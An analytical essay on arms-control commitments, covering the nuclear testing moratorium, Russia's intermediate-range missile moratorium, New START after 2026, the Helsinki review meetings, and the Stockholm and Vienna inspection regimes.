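In February 2026, two US officials accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that it could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data could not show what had caused them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts the events more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, repeats the American accusation and places the test at the site itself.

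China denied the charge in private talks with American officials, according to *WSJ*, Govorit Moskva's Russian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. In October 2026, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. The visits could partly replace the inspections that the treaty cannot yet provide.

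The United States had not resumed nuclear explosive testing as of 9 October 2026. That day Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, described the worldwide moratorium as still in place but facing "unprecedented new challenges". On 30 September NNSA had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests.

The wording "on an equal basis" makes American restraint conditional, and the condition concerns very small tests, the one kind that nobody can reliably detect. The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the test ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. A large test would be obvious within hours, but suspicion about a very small one can last for years, as this one has.

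The moratorium has probably lasted so long because the main powers have had little to gain from testing. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions and has the most data. China has tested far less often and would learn more than the United States from a new round of tests.

### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, 2019–25

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres. Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles in the banned range in any region until American ones appeared there.

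NATO said the offer was not credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin tried to meet this objection by offering to keep the missile out of European Russia if NATO made a matching promise. He also suggested mutual inspections. Russia could visit American missile-defence sites in Europe, whose launchers it suspected could also fire cruise missiles, and NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in the Kaliningrad region.

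The United States never accepted the moratorium or the inspections. It came closest in January 2022, when it offered to discuss a way of confirming that the sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in return for similar access to two missile bases in Russia. The offer was part of a leaked reply to a much wider set of Russian demands. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the idea went no further.

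On 4 August 2025, the Russian foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. The ministry pointed to American deployments in Europe and Asia. The clearest example was the Typhon, a ground-based Tomahawk launcher that the US Army had sent to the Philippines in April 2024. The Arms Control Association notes that the INF Treaty would have banned it. The United States had therefore met the moratorium's own condition for ending it, at least in Asia.

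But Russia may not have been holding back much. If the American account of the 9M729 is right, Russia was already breaking its promise when it made it. Photographs don't show a missile's range, and the two sides never agreed on a way to check it. In October 2025, after the moratorium had ended, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that distance is correct, the range of 480 kilometres that Russia had declared was false.

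The moratorium makes more sense as a promise not to deploy missiles that Russia did not yet have. In November 2024, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, and called the strike a combat test, which let it maintain that it had deployed nothing. On 1 August 2025, Putin said that the first production Oreshnik had entered service, and Russia ended the moratorium three days later.

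Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill, thinks that the moratorium failed mostly because the other side did not reciprocate, but that it somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe while it lasted. The slowing is hard to confirm because, apart from the disputed 9M729, neither side had many missiles of this kind to deploy in the first three years. The US Army did not receive its first Typhon until late 2022. Both explanations for the moratorium's end can be true, since the American deployments gave Russia a reason to stop observing it just when a Russian missile was ready.

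### New START's limits after February 2026

New START, a US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

New START's limits rested partly on political promises in its last three years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits until the treaty ran out, and the United States said it would do the same. Russia also stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023). In the last full data exchange, from September 2022, Russia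 declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States declared 1,420.

#### An offer without an answer

On 22 September 2025, Putin publicly offered to keep to the limits for at least a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. Trump told reporters the offer sounded like a good idea. But according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), Moscow never received a formal reply. The ministry concluded that the two countries were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations". On the day of expiry, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". He wanted China to join it, which Beijing had repeatedly refused to do.

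The foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then softened the Russian position. On 11 February he told parliament that the moratorium "will remain as long as the U.S. doesn't exceed these limits", as quoted by Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The two Russian statements are compatible, because Russia meant to keep observing the limits for the moment while no longer recognising a commitment to do so.

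Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal arrangement to observe the limits for at least six months. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", which fits Russia's preference since the 1990s for negotiated agreements. Christopher Yeaw, a senior US arms control official, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement", and added that the matter was in the president's hands. Another official, Thomas DiNanno, had said that the United States would expand its forces "if directed by the President". So the United States had neither accepted the limits nor announced that it would exceed them.

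#### What each side can see

Stefanovich judged in March 2026 that Russia still seemed to be observing the limits "to some extent". It is hard to be more definite without inspectors. Satellites can find silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot check the number of warheads actually loaded on each missile, which is what New START counted. SALT II's cruder counting rule would be easier to apply today. *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warns that estimates of the other side's forces will become less precise without inspections. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, expects commanders to respond to the uncertainty by asking for more weapons.

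An American breach might be easier to notice than a Russian one. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes on the navy's Ohio-class submarines. The navy closed four tubes on each of 14 boats, 56 in all, to meet the treaty's limits. In September 2022 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the number allowed under the treaty's wider ceiling. From there, reopening even one tube would break the ceiling unless the military retired another launcher or bomber. Russia could follow much of this work through public budgets. Both countries would find it harder to detect extra warheads on each other's existing missiles. By some estimates the United States could deploy 1,900 more warheads within a decade, and Russia has even more in reserve.

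#### The position in late 2026

Russian officials began to speak of the offer as a failure. In July, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the United States had chosen an arms race after declining to observe the limits voluntarily. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that on 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of former Soviet republics, expressed regret that nobody had carried out the proposal to keep the treaty's status quo. These statements suggest that Moscow no longer expects much from Lavrov's pledge, though they do not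 formally withdraw it.

Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. Their joint statement promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The leaders gave no timetable, and Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

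The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought has been a poor guide to how states behave. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed it in 1985, and the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. One possible sign of movement was that Xi, in remarks released before the summit, did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join arms control. But the day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

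As of early December 2026, the New START limits have no joint endorsement, and the United States and Russia neither meet nor exchange data to maintain them. Both countries may still be within the limits. Putin's original offer ran until February 2027, and Lavrov's version had no end date.

### Why some limits lasted

A matching declaration from the rival seems to matter less than one might expect. SALT II's limits lasted about seven years with declarations from both sides, and Russia's missile moratorium lasted six years without a matching one. The lack of a reply did more harm when the two sides disagreed about facts. The United States could take its complaints about SALT II to a standing US–Soviet commission, but Russia and NATO had no forum for settling their dispute over the range of the 9M729 missile.

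A precise condition also has both benefits and drawbacks. Putin's pledge on intermediate-range missiles named a visible event that would end it. The United States therefore knew what to avoid, but Russia had a ready reason to leave once the Typhon had reached the Philippines. Reagan's condition of "equal restraint" was vaguer, which let him overlook alleged violations for two years and then stop observing the limits when he chose.

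Visibility did not preserve the SALT II limit either, since the United States openly exceeded it with a bomber that anyone could count. Being able to see the other side's conduct mainly protects a commitment from unfounded suspicion. Disputes over explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify are straining the test moratorium, and similar disputes over warheads could strain the New START limits.

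In both failures, a government had a new weapon ready to deploy. The United States had cruise missiles for its bombers in 1986, and by 2025 it had the Typhon and Russia had the Oreshnik. The testing moratoria have lasted longest. The main powers had the least to gain by ending them, and India stood to lose its nuclear trade if it tested. With so few cases, this pattern is only tentative, but it is discouraging for the New START limits because the United States and Russia both have spare warheads in storage and the United States has already set aside money for the launch tubes.

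## Review meetings and the Helsinki Final Act

The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 promised to meet in two years to examine how each had carried out the agreement, and when they met, they agreed to meet again. The meetings kept this political commitment going through the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, although the Soviet Union was breaking its human rights promises for much of that time. The United States and Russia have no scheduled meeting at which they must explain how far they are keeping to New START's limits.

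### The bargain of 1975

Moscow first proposed a European security conference in 1954, with the United States only as an observer. Leonid Brezhnev revived the idea in 1966. As Fry (1993) recounts in *The Helsinki Process*, the Soviet Union wanted the West to accept the borders and political order that had emerged in Eastern Europe after 1945. It also wanted more trade. Western European governments wanted people and information to cross those borders more freely. After two years of negotiation, the leaders of 33 European states, the United States and Canada signed the Final Act on 1 August 1975.

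The Final Act begins with ten principles. States would respect each other's sovereignty, refrain from using or threatening force, treat frontiers as inviolable, respect territorial integrity, settle disputes peacefully and stay out of each other's internal affairs. They would also respect human rights and the self-determination of peoples, cooperate, and fulfil their legal obligations in good faith. Frontiers could still change "by peaceful means and by agreement", so German reunification remained possible.

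The Final Act's other promises fell into three groups, known as baskets. The first covered security, including notice of large military exercises, and the second covered trade, science and the environment. In the third, states promised to make it easier for families to reunite, for citizens of different states to marry and for foreign journalists to work.

Two less prominent provisions became important later. *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), produced by the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), describes all ten principles as "of primary significance", so a government had no textual basis for claiming that non-intervention outranked human rights. The signatories also promised to publish the text at home and make it as widely known as possible. As a result, millions of newspaper readers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe learned that their governments had confirmed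 a right to "know and act upon" their rights.

Few people in Washington expected much from the Helsinki Final Act. Henry Kissinger remarked that the Soviets could write the third basket "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make (Pap, 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*). American critics thought President Gerald Ford was accepting Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and the *Wall Street Journal* urged him not to go to Helsinki.

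### How the review worked

The negotiators disagreed about how permanent the follow-up should be. The neutral and non-aligned states wanted binding arrangements because they had no seat in the two alliances' talks on reducing forces. The final text, which a briefing in the Ford Library describes as a compromise, scheduled one main meeting, in Belgrade in 1977, and left the participants there to decide whether to hold more.

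At a preparatory meeting in the summer of 1977, diplomats set the rules for the main review meeting. These rules, known as the Yellow Book, required delegates to review how states had carried out the Final Act and then consider new proposals. The meeting could not end until delegates had agreed on a concluding document and set the date and place of the next meeting. Every decision needed consensus, so one government could delay the meeting's end, but it could not easily let the process lapse by doing nothing.

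The approaching Belgrade review meeting prompted some governments to make humanitarian gestures. The Soviet Union let about 1,800 Jews emigrate each month shortly before the meeting, up from an average of about 1,150 in 1976. Czechoslovakia settled 13 of 20 outstanding cases in which children were waiting to join families in the United States. These gestures helped people, but they required little of the governments and were easy to stop once the meeting was over.

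At the meetings, any delegation could raise another state's record. Soviet delegates called this interference in their internal affairs, but they also attacked the United States over unemployment and racial discrimination. Fry thinks these attacks helped establish that states could demand explanations from each other. Some Soviet criticism was fair. At Vienna in the late 1980s, Soviet delegates complained about a 1952 American law that kept out foreigners for political reasons. The chairman of the American body that monitored compliance with the Final Act also condemned the law, and Congress removed the restrictions in 1990.

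Much of the evidence for this criticism came from private citizens. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to report on Soviet compliance. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, about 300 people signed Charter 77, and signatories began to publish reports on whether the government was following its own laws and international commitments.

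In June 1976 the US Congress created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, or Helsinki Commission, over the objections of the Ford White House. Members of Congress had visited Moscow soon after the signing, and dissidents there had pressed them to act. The commission brought together legislators and officials to document violations, and its members and staff later sat on American delegations. That connection was important because, as Andrei Zagorski notes in a book that Pap reviews, non-governmental groups never gained direct access to the process and had to work through Western governments.

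Review meetings could close only by consensus, so each side could demand something before agreeing to end one. Western governments wanted stronger promises on human rights. The Soviet Union wanted new talks on military security, which gave it a reason to stay at the meetings while other delegates criticised it.

### Belgrade, 1977–78

The first review meeting opened on 4 October 1977. President Jimmy Carter had made human rights central to American foreign policy, and the head of the US delegation, Arthur Goldberg, named persecuted activists and the governments responsible. Several Western European diplomats thought this would wreck the process. Their governments had been getting ethnic minorities out of the East through quieter contacts, and the diplomats felt they had more to lose than the Americans did.

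Delegates to the Belgrade review meeting made more than 90 proposals and adopted none. The Soviet Union refused to allow any mention of human rights in the concluding document, which recorded little more than that the states had met, disagreed and would meet again in Madrid in 1980. The head of the Swiss delegation called the meeting 1 percent success and 99 percent failure.

Shortly before the meeting, the Helsinki Commission's *Implementation of the Final Act* (1977) judged progress "inadequate" but better than the Commission had expected. It dismissed many of the communist governments' gestures as "largely cosmetic" and also found shortcomings in how France, Britain and the United States issued visas. The meeting did little to improve this record, but it set a precedent for raising individual cases and scheduled the next meeting in Madrid.

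### Madrid, 1980–83

The second meeting nearly failed to open. By then Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and Soviet negotiators wanted to cut the time for reviewing past conduct. With no agenda agreed, the Spanish hosts opened the meeting 15 minutes before midnight on the scheduled day, 11 November 1980. To get a review at all, Western governments gave up the rule that the meeting must set a date for another. For most of the next three years, the Soviet Union would not agree to a further meeting unless it got a conference on military security.

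The review was more thorough than at Belgrade. The US delegation cited 60 individual cases, and more governments criticised the Soviet Union. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, Western delegates refused to negotiate new commitments while Poland was violating existing ones. In March 1982 the meeting adjourned for eight months.

The participating states finally reached agreement in 1983. The Soviet Union got its security conference, which opened in Stockholm the next year and led to rules on military notification and inspection. Western governments got meetings on human rights and on contacts between people, along with a promise that states would decide on family reunification and marriage applications within six months. The agreement also affirmed workers' right to form trade unions, a response to Poland's suppression of the Solidarity union. The states agreed to meet again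 in Vienna in 1986.

The new promises had little immediate effect. Fry judged that Soviet conduct under the Final Act had fallen to its lowest point since 1975. Days before the closing session, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

### Vienna, 1986–89

When the third meeting opened in November 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev had been in power for 20 months. His diplomats were willing to meet private campaigners and discuss individual cases, and they surprised the other delegations by offering to host a human rights conference in Moscow. But the negotiations moved slowly. In March 1988, the head of the US delegation, Warren Zimmermann, reported that the Soviet Union had released about 300 political prisoners and still held a similar number.

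The neutral and non-aligned states produced a compromise draft that May, and the Soviet Union accepted it in August as a basis for agreement. Romania held out until January 1989, when it joined the consensus required to adopt the document but declared that it would not carry out the provisions it had objected to.

The Vienna document went much further than the earlier ones. Governments promised to respect the rights of people who monitored compliance, stop jamming foreign radio broadcasts and decide family applications within set time limits. They also set up a procedure for raising human rights cases with each other between meetings, and scheduled three human rights conferences, the last in Moscow. In return, the Soviet Union got further talks on military security, including some between the two alliances on conventional forces. Yet Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany began new crackdowns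 as the meeting ended.

At the Moscow conference in October 1991, less than three months before the Soviet Union dissolved, the participating states declared that human rights commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern" to all of them. Sixteen years after the Final Act, this settled on paper the argument over whether raising another state's human rights record was interference in its internal affairs.

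### What happened to the monitors

The people who supplied the evidence ran far greater risks than the diplomats who used it. Soviet police arrested Orlov and four other activists in early 1977, months before the Belgrade meeting opened and after his group had published 19 reports. A court sent him to a labour camp for seven years, and in 1980 the authorities put him in solitary confinement for six months for protesting about camp conditions and interference with his letters. They imprisoned or exiled most of the Ukrainian group and confined some activists in psychiatric hospitals. In Czechoslovakia, police arrested the playwright Václav Havel and other spokesmen for Charter 77, and many signatories lost their jobs.

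Western criticism at the review meetings did not stop repression in the Eastern bloc. Douglas Selvage, who studied the files of communist security services, found that the services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc by 1980–82, so some of the worst repression took place while delegates in Madrid were reading out the victims' names.

The review had more effect later, when Moscow wanted the Vienna meeting to succeed. Shortly before it began, the Soviet authorities let Orlov leave for the United States as part of a deal over an arrested American journalist and an accused Soviet spy. Anatoly Marchenko, another founder of the Moscow group, smuggled out an appeal to the Vienna delegates describing his treatment before he died in prison on 8 December 1986. Neutral states that had avoided naming the Soviet Union now named it. The following week, Gorbachev telephoned the physicist Andrei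 Sakharov and told him his internal exile was over.

The monitors did not ask Western governments to leave the Helsinki process, even though those governments could be accused of using people they could not protect. In August 1980, the Moscow group urged the United States not to boycott the Madrid meeting, because it would draw attention to abuses. Natan Sharansky, one of the group's founding members, told the Helsinki Commission in 1986 that he would not have been in Washington without the Helsinki process. He advised the West to keep taking part and to refuse progress on anything else until there was progress on the third basket.

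### Did the Final Act change communist states?

The political scientist Daniel Thomas made the best-known case for a large effect in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). He argues that the human rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule, partly by giving opposition groups a common platform. Kai Hebel, who has written a book on Britain's part in the negotiations, takes a similar view in *The Helsinki Final Act*, a fiftieth-anniversary essay for Engelsberg Ideas. He credits the dissidents' dossiers and the follow-up meetings with helping to "corrode the Soviet empire".

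Ian Bond, a foreign policy analyst, is more sceptical about the meetings. In *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025), he credits the Final Act with a key role in ending the Cold War but describes the review meetings of the first decade as unproductive. He thinks communist governments took their human rights commitments seriously only after Gorbachev came to power. Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, takes a middle position in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*. He thinks the Final Act did not cause the end of communist rule but may have accelerated it.

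One way to distinguish between these views is to check whether conduct improved in step with the meetings. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union is a rough test, because Western delegates raised it constantly and Fry gives annual figures from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,733 | Negotiations on the Final Act begin in Geneva |
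| 1976 | 14,261 | First full year after the signing |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Belgrade meeting opens |
| 1979 | 51,320 | US and Soviet leaders sign SALT II |
| 1980 | 21,471 | Madrid meeting opens, after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1983 | 1,314 | Madrid meeting ends |
| 1986 | 914 | Vienna meeting opens |
| 1987 | 8,155 | Vienna meeting continues |

These figures support the sceptics. Emigration was higher in 1973, before the Final Act, than in 1976 or 1977. It peaked in 1979, when no main review meeting was in session and Moscow wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. By the year the Madrid meeting ended, it had fallen by 97 percent. The state of East–West relations seems to have mattered much more than whether a review was under way.

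Differences between countries also count against a simple version of the Helsinki effect. All the Warsaw Pact governments had signed the same text and heard the same criticism, yet by the late 1980s Hungary was co-sponsoring a Canadian proposal on minority rights while Romania was rejecting new human rights commitments. Albania, which had stayed out until 1991, also lost its communist government soon afterwards, but this comparison is weak because its government fell after those of its neighbours.

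Internal records would be better evidence than the numbers, which cannot show why leaders acted. Thomas's case would be stronger if Soviet leaders released prisoners because they expected criticism at Vienna, or because their advisers had come to accept the Helsinki norms. It would be weaker if they had already decided on the releases for domestic reasons and only timed them to suit the meeting. It would also help to know how many organisers of the 1989 protests had come through the monitoring groups. Havel had, and he became president of Czechoslovakia that December, but he is only one example.

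The archival work that Pap reviews suggests an answer between the two. Selvage found that the security services could crush the groups at home but not the network of supporters abroad, and that their governments still needed Western economic help and arms control. Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage". Oliver Bange, another contributor to the book, argues that Gorbachev traded human rights concessions for progress on military security, which the East German secret police considered a "sell-out".

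If Selvage and Bange are right, the review meetings had little power of their own, but they kept a list of unmet promises in view and gave Western governments a regular place to demand concessions on them in return for what the West offered. The Soviet Union began to make many of those concessions when it had a leader who wanted what was on offer. The first decade therefore looks less wasted than Bond suggests, since there might have been no such list in 1986 if the states had given up after Belgrade.

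### The Final Act today

The conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995 and now has 57 participating states. At a summit in Astana in 2010, all the states then taking part, including Russia, reaffirmed the Final Act. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These acts broke the promises on force, frontiers and territorial integrity that Moscow itself had sought in 1975. Bond judges that Vladimir Putin has violated all ten principles.

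Russia has also weakened the means of review. According to Bond, it has refused to deal with experts investigating abuses in occupied Ukraine or to allow inspections of military activity, and it has revived the argument that criticism of its human rights record is interference. In 2021 it blocked the annual human rights review meeting, and from 2022 the country chairing the OSCE organised its own conference instead.

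Bond also criticises the West. NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo hardly respected the Helsinki principles, and Western governments sent OSCE missions to post-communist countries while keeping the organisation out of Northern Ireland. These faults are much less serious than an invasion, but they made it easier for Moscow to portray review as something the West did to others.

The OSCE still functions, but with difficulty. On 27 November 2026, it announced that its members had agreed on a 2027 budget (OSCE, 2026). The Ukrainian news site h.ua reports that this was the second budget in a row to be agreed, after five years of deadlock. Delegations from all 57 states attended the ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 December, but the American and Russian foreign ministers stayed away. Ukraine used the meeting to demand the release of three members of the OSCE's former monitoring mission whom Russia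 still holds.

OSCE states have had trouble agreeing on who should chair the organisation next. The OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office Cassis convenes reinforced Permanent Council to discuss future Chair* (2026) announced a special meeting on the question on 19 November, and Euronews reported on 3 December that the states were still trying to settle it. The OSCE said the Lugano meeting closed on 4 December with a call to preserve the organisation's "ability to act".

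The participating states still endorse the Final Act and maintain its institutions from one budget to the next. Russia no longer keeps the Act's central security promises, though most of the other participants do. Bond argues against closing the OSCE because Russia and the West will eventually need something like it to manage their conflicts. The Madrid meeting gives that argument some support, since the process survived three bad years and was still in place when Soviet policy changed. But the Soviet Union stayed at Madrid partly to get a security conference, which gave the other states leverage. It is harder to identify anything Russia now wants from the OSCE that would give them similar leverage.

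## Notifications, data exchange and inspections

The security conference that the Soviet Union secured at Madrid ended with a right of inspection in a document that had no legal force. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, argue that some arms control measures are difficult to carry out without a legal basis. Inspection might seem to be one of them, because few measures are more intrusive than letting a rival's officers examine one's army.

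### From voluntary notice to compulsory inspection

In the Final Act, states promised to give each other 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Diplomats came to call such steps, agreed to make military activity easier to predict, confidence- and security-building measures. The Final Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* explains that states might misread each other's activities without "clear and timely information", and records that the notice rule "rests upon a voluntary basis".

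The rule had large gaps. It covered only a strip of Soviet territory 250 kilometres deep, and the host could choose whether to invite observers. If a notice was false or incomplete, no other state had a right to inspect. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging the Polish government, the Soviet Union held Zapad-81, an exercise with about 100,000 troops, and left the number out of its notice. The Reagan administration called this a violation but could do little more than complain.

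The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984. Within a week, NATO had proposed data on the organisation and location of forces, yearly forecasts of exercises, 45 days' notice, compulsory invitations to observers, and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and the two sides argued over this for 18 months. A deal became possible only when Moscow accepted inspection in late summer 1986, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The conference had to end by 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the text three days later.

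NATO got most of what it had asked for, except the data on forces. States would give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers from every other participating state if at least 17,000 troops took part. The rules applied across Europe as far east as the Urals. The measures were to be "politically binding" from 1 January 1987.

Under the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a state that doubted another's compliance could demand to inspect a particular area. It had to give reasons, but the host couldn't delay the inspection by disputing them. The inspectors could work on the ground, from the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and they sent their report to all the participants.

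A host state had to accept only three inspections a year, each from a different state, and could keep inspectors out of military installations, vehicles, ships and aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that negotiators spent many hours on the procedures to ensure that an American team flying over the Soviet Union would go exactly where it wanted. A state's allies could have used up its quota with friendly inspections, but the participants promised in a statement attached to the document not to use their alliances to get around the system.

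The United States made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet army thus received foreign inspectors under a political commitment more than three months before the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which also provided for on-site inspections.

### An exercise with 20,000 troops

Suppose that a state planned to exercise two divisions, with 20,000 troops in all, on its own European territory from 1 June 1988. The Stockholm rules set this timetable:

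| Date | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| By 15 November 1987 | List the exercise in a calendar sent to the other 34 participants, with its purpose, area, expected size and length, and a 14-day period in which it would start |
| By 20 April 1988 | Send all of them written notice of the exact dates and area, the command level, and the numbers of troops, divisions, tanks, heavy guns, helicopters and planned aircraft sorties; invite up to two observers from each |
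| By 11 May | Receive replies to the invitations, if it had sent them on 20 April |
| From 1 June | Brief the observers daily and show them the main combat units |

A neighbour might suspect that an exercise actually involved 50,000 troops. That would be a serious breach, because states had promised not to hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the previous November's calendar. The neighbour could ask for clarification and send the two observers it was allowed, but the host decided what they saw.

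If the neighbour still had doubts, it could request an inspection. A request at noon on 3 June would require a reply by noon on 4 June, and up to four inspectors could cross the border by midnight and spend 48 hours in the area. Excluding travel time, the neighbour would have its answer three and a half days after the request. Four inspectors should be able to tell two divisions from five in that time, though they couldn't count 50,000 soldiers. In the repeated game, an inspection shortens the detection delay.

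The Stockholm accord exempted exercises that came as a surprise to the troops themselves from its requirement of 42 days' notice. States had to announce these exercises only when they began, and had to invite observers only if they lasted more than 72 hours. The exemption was reasonable because armies need to test their readiness without warning, but it also covered the kind of sudden movement that neighbours feared most. *Accord at Stockholm*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was therefore a little too generous in concluding that no state could now mass its forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and compulsory inspection.

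### The Vienna Document, 1990–2011

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990 of the negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990) built on the Stockholm rules and added the yearly exchange of military data that NATO had failed to get in 1986. The data covered the organisation of forces, their manpower and their main weapons. To check the data, a state could make an evaluation visit to a unit at its normal base. Each year, a state had to accept one visit for every 60 units it reported, up to a maximum of 15 visits.

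Under another new rule, a state that saw unusual, unannounced military activity outside normal bases could ask for an explanation, and the other state had 48 hours to reply. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the first state could call a meeting. The participants also agreed to meet every year specifically to discuss how they were carrying out the Vienna Document.

The participating states replaced the Vienna Document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Some of the changes closed off ways of preparing for war without holding an exercise, such as quietly filling half-staffed units with reservists. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1992 of the negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1992) required states to report such an increase if it exceeded 1,500 troops in a unit or 5,000 in a larger formation. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building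 Measures* (1999) lowered these figures to 1,000 and 3,000.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of land exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days, from 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, among other triggers |
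| Data | None beyond the notices | Yearly calendar of exercises | Calendar and yearly data on forces and weapons |
| Checks on the ground | None | Three inspections a year | Three inspections a year and up to 15 evaluation visits |

The thresholds in the last column, also listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, date mostly from 1992. As armies shrank after the Cold War, fewer exercises reached them. European armies that had operated in divisions came to train in brigades of a few thousand, below the 9,000-troop threshold.

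The OSCE states took 12 years to agree on the last replacement for the Vienna Document. In *Vienna Document 2011*, the OSCE celebrated the end of an "11-year deadlock" and explained that states would now reissue the document at least every five years. Pierre von Arx, the diplomat who coordinated the update, wrote in July 2011 that the Vienna Document was a success with a high level of implementation (von Arx 2012, *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*). He was probably right about the implementation, since most participants had no reason to hide anything from each other.

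### Staying below the thresholds

States immediately began adjusting their exercises to the thresholds. In 1986 the West German army held seven divisional exercises large enough to count under the Stockholm rules. It planned only four for 1987 and cut many others to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops, just below the new threshold of 13,000. This meant that fewer large forces were moving near the East German border, which was a large part of the rules' purpose, though one could also call it evasion.

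Russia's later use of the thresholds is harder to defend. In September 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise, Zapad-2017, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers from every participating state. Western governments thought that several linked exercises were taking place at once under different names and that the true total was several times larger. The rules count troops in a single activity under one command, so a government can claim to comply by splitting an exercise on paper.

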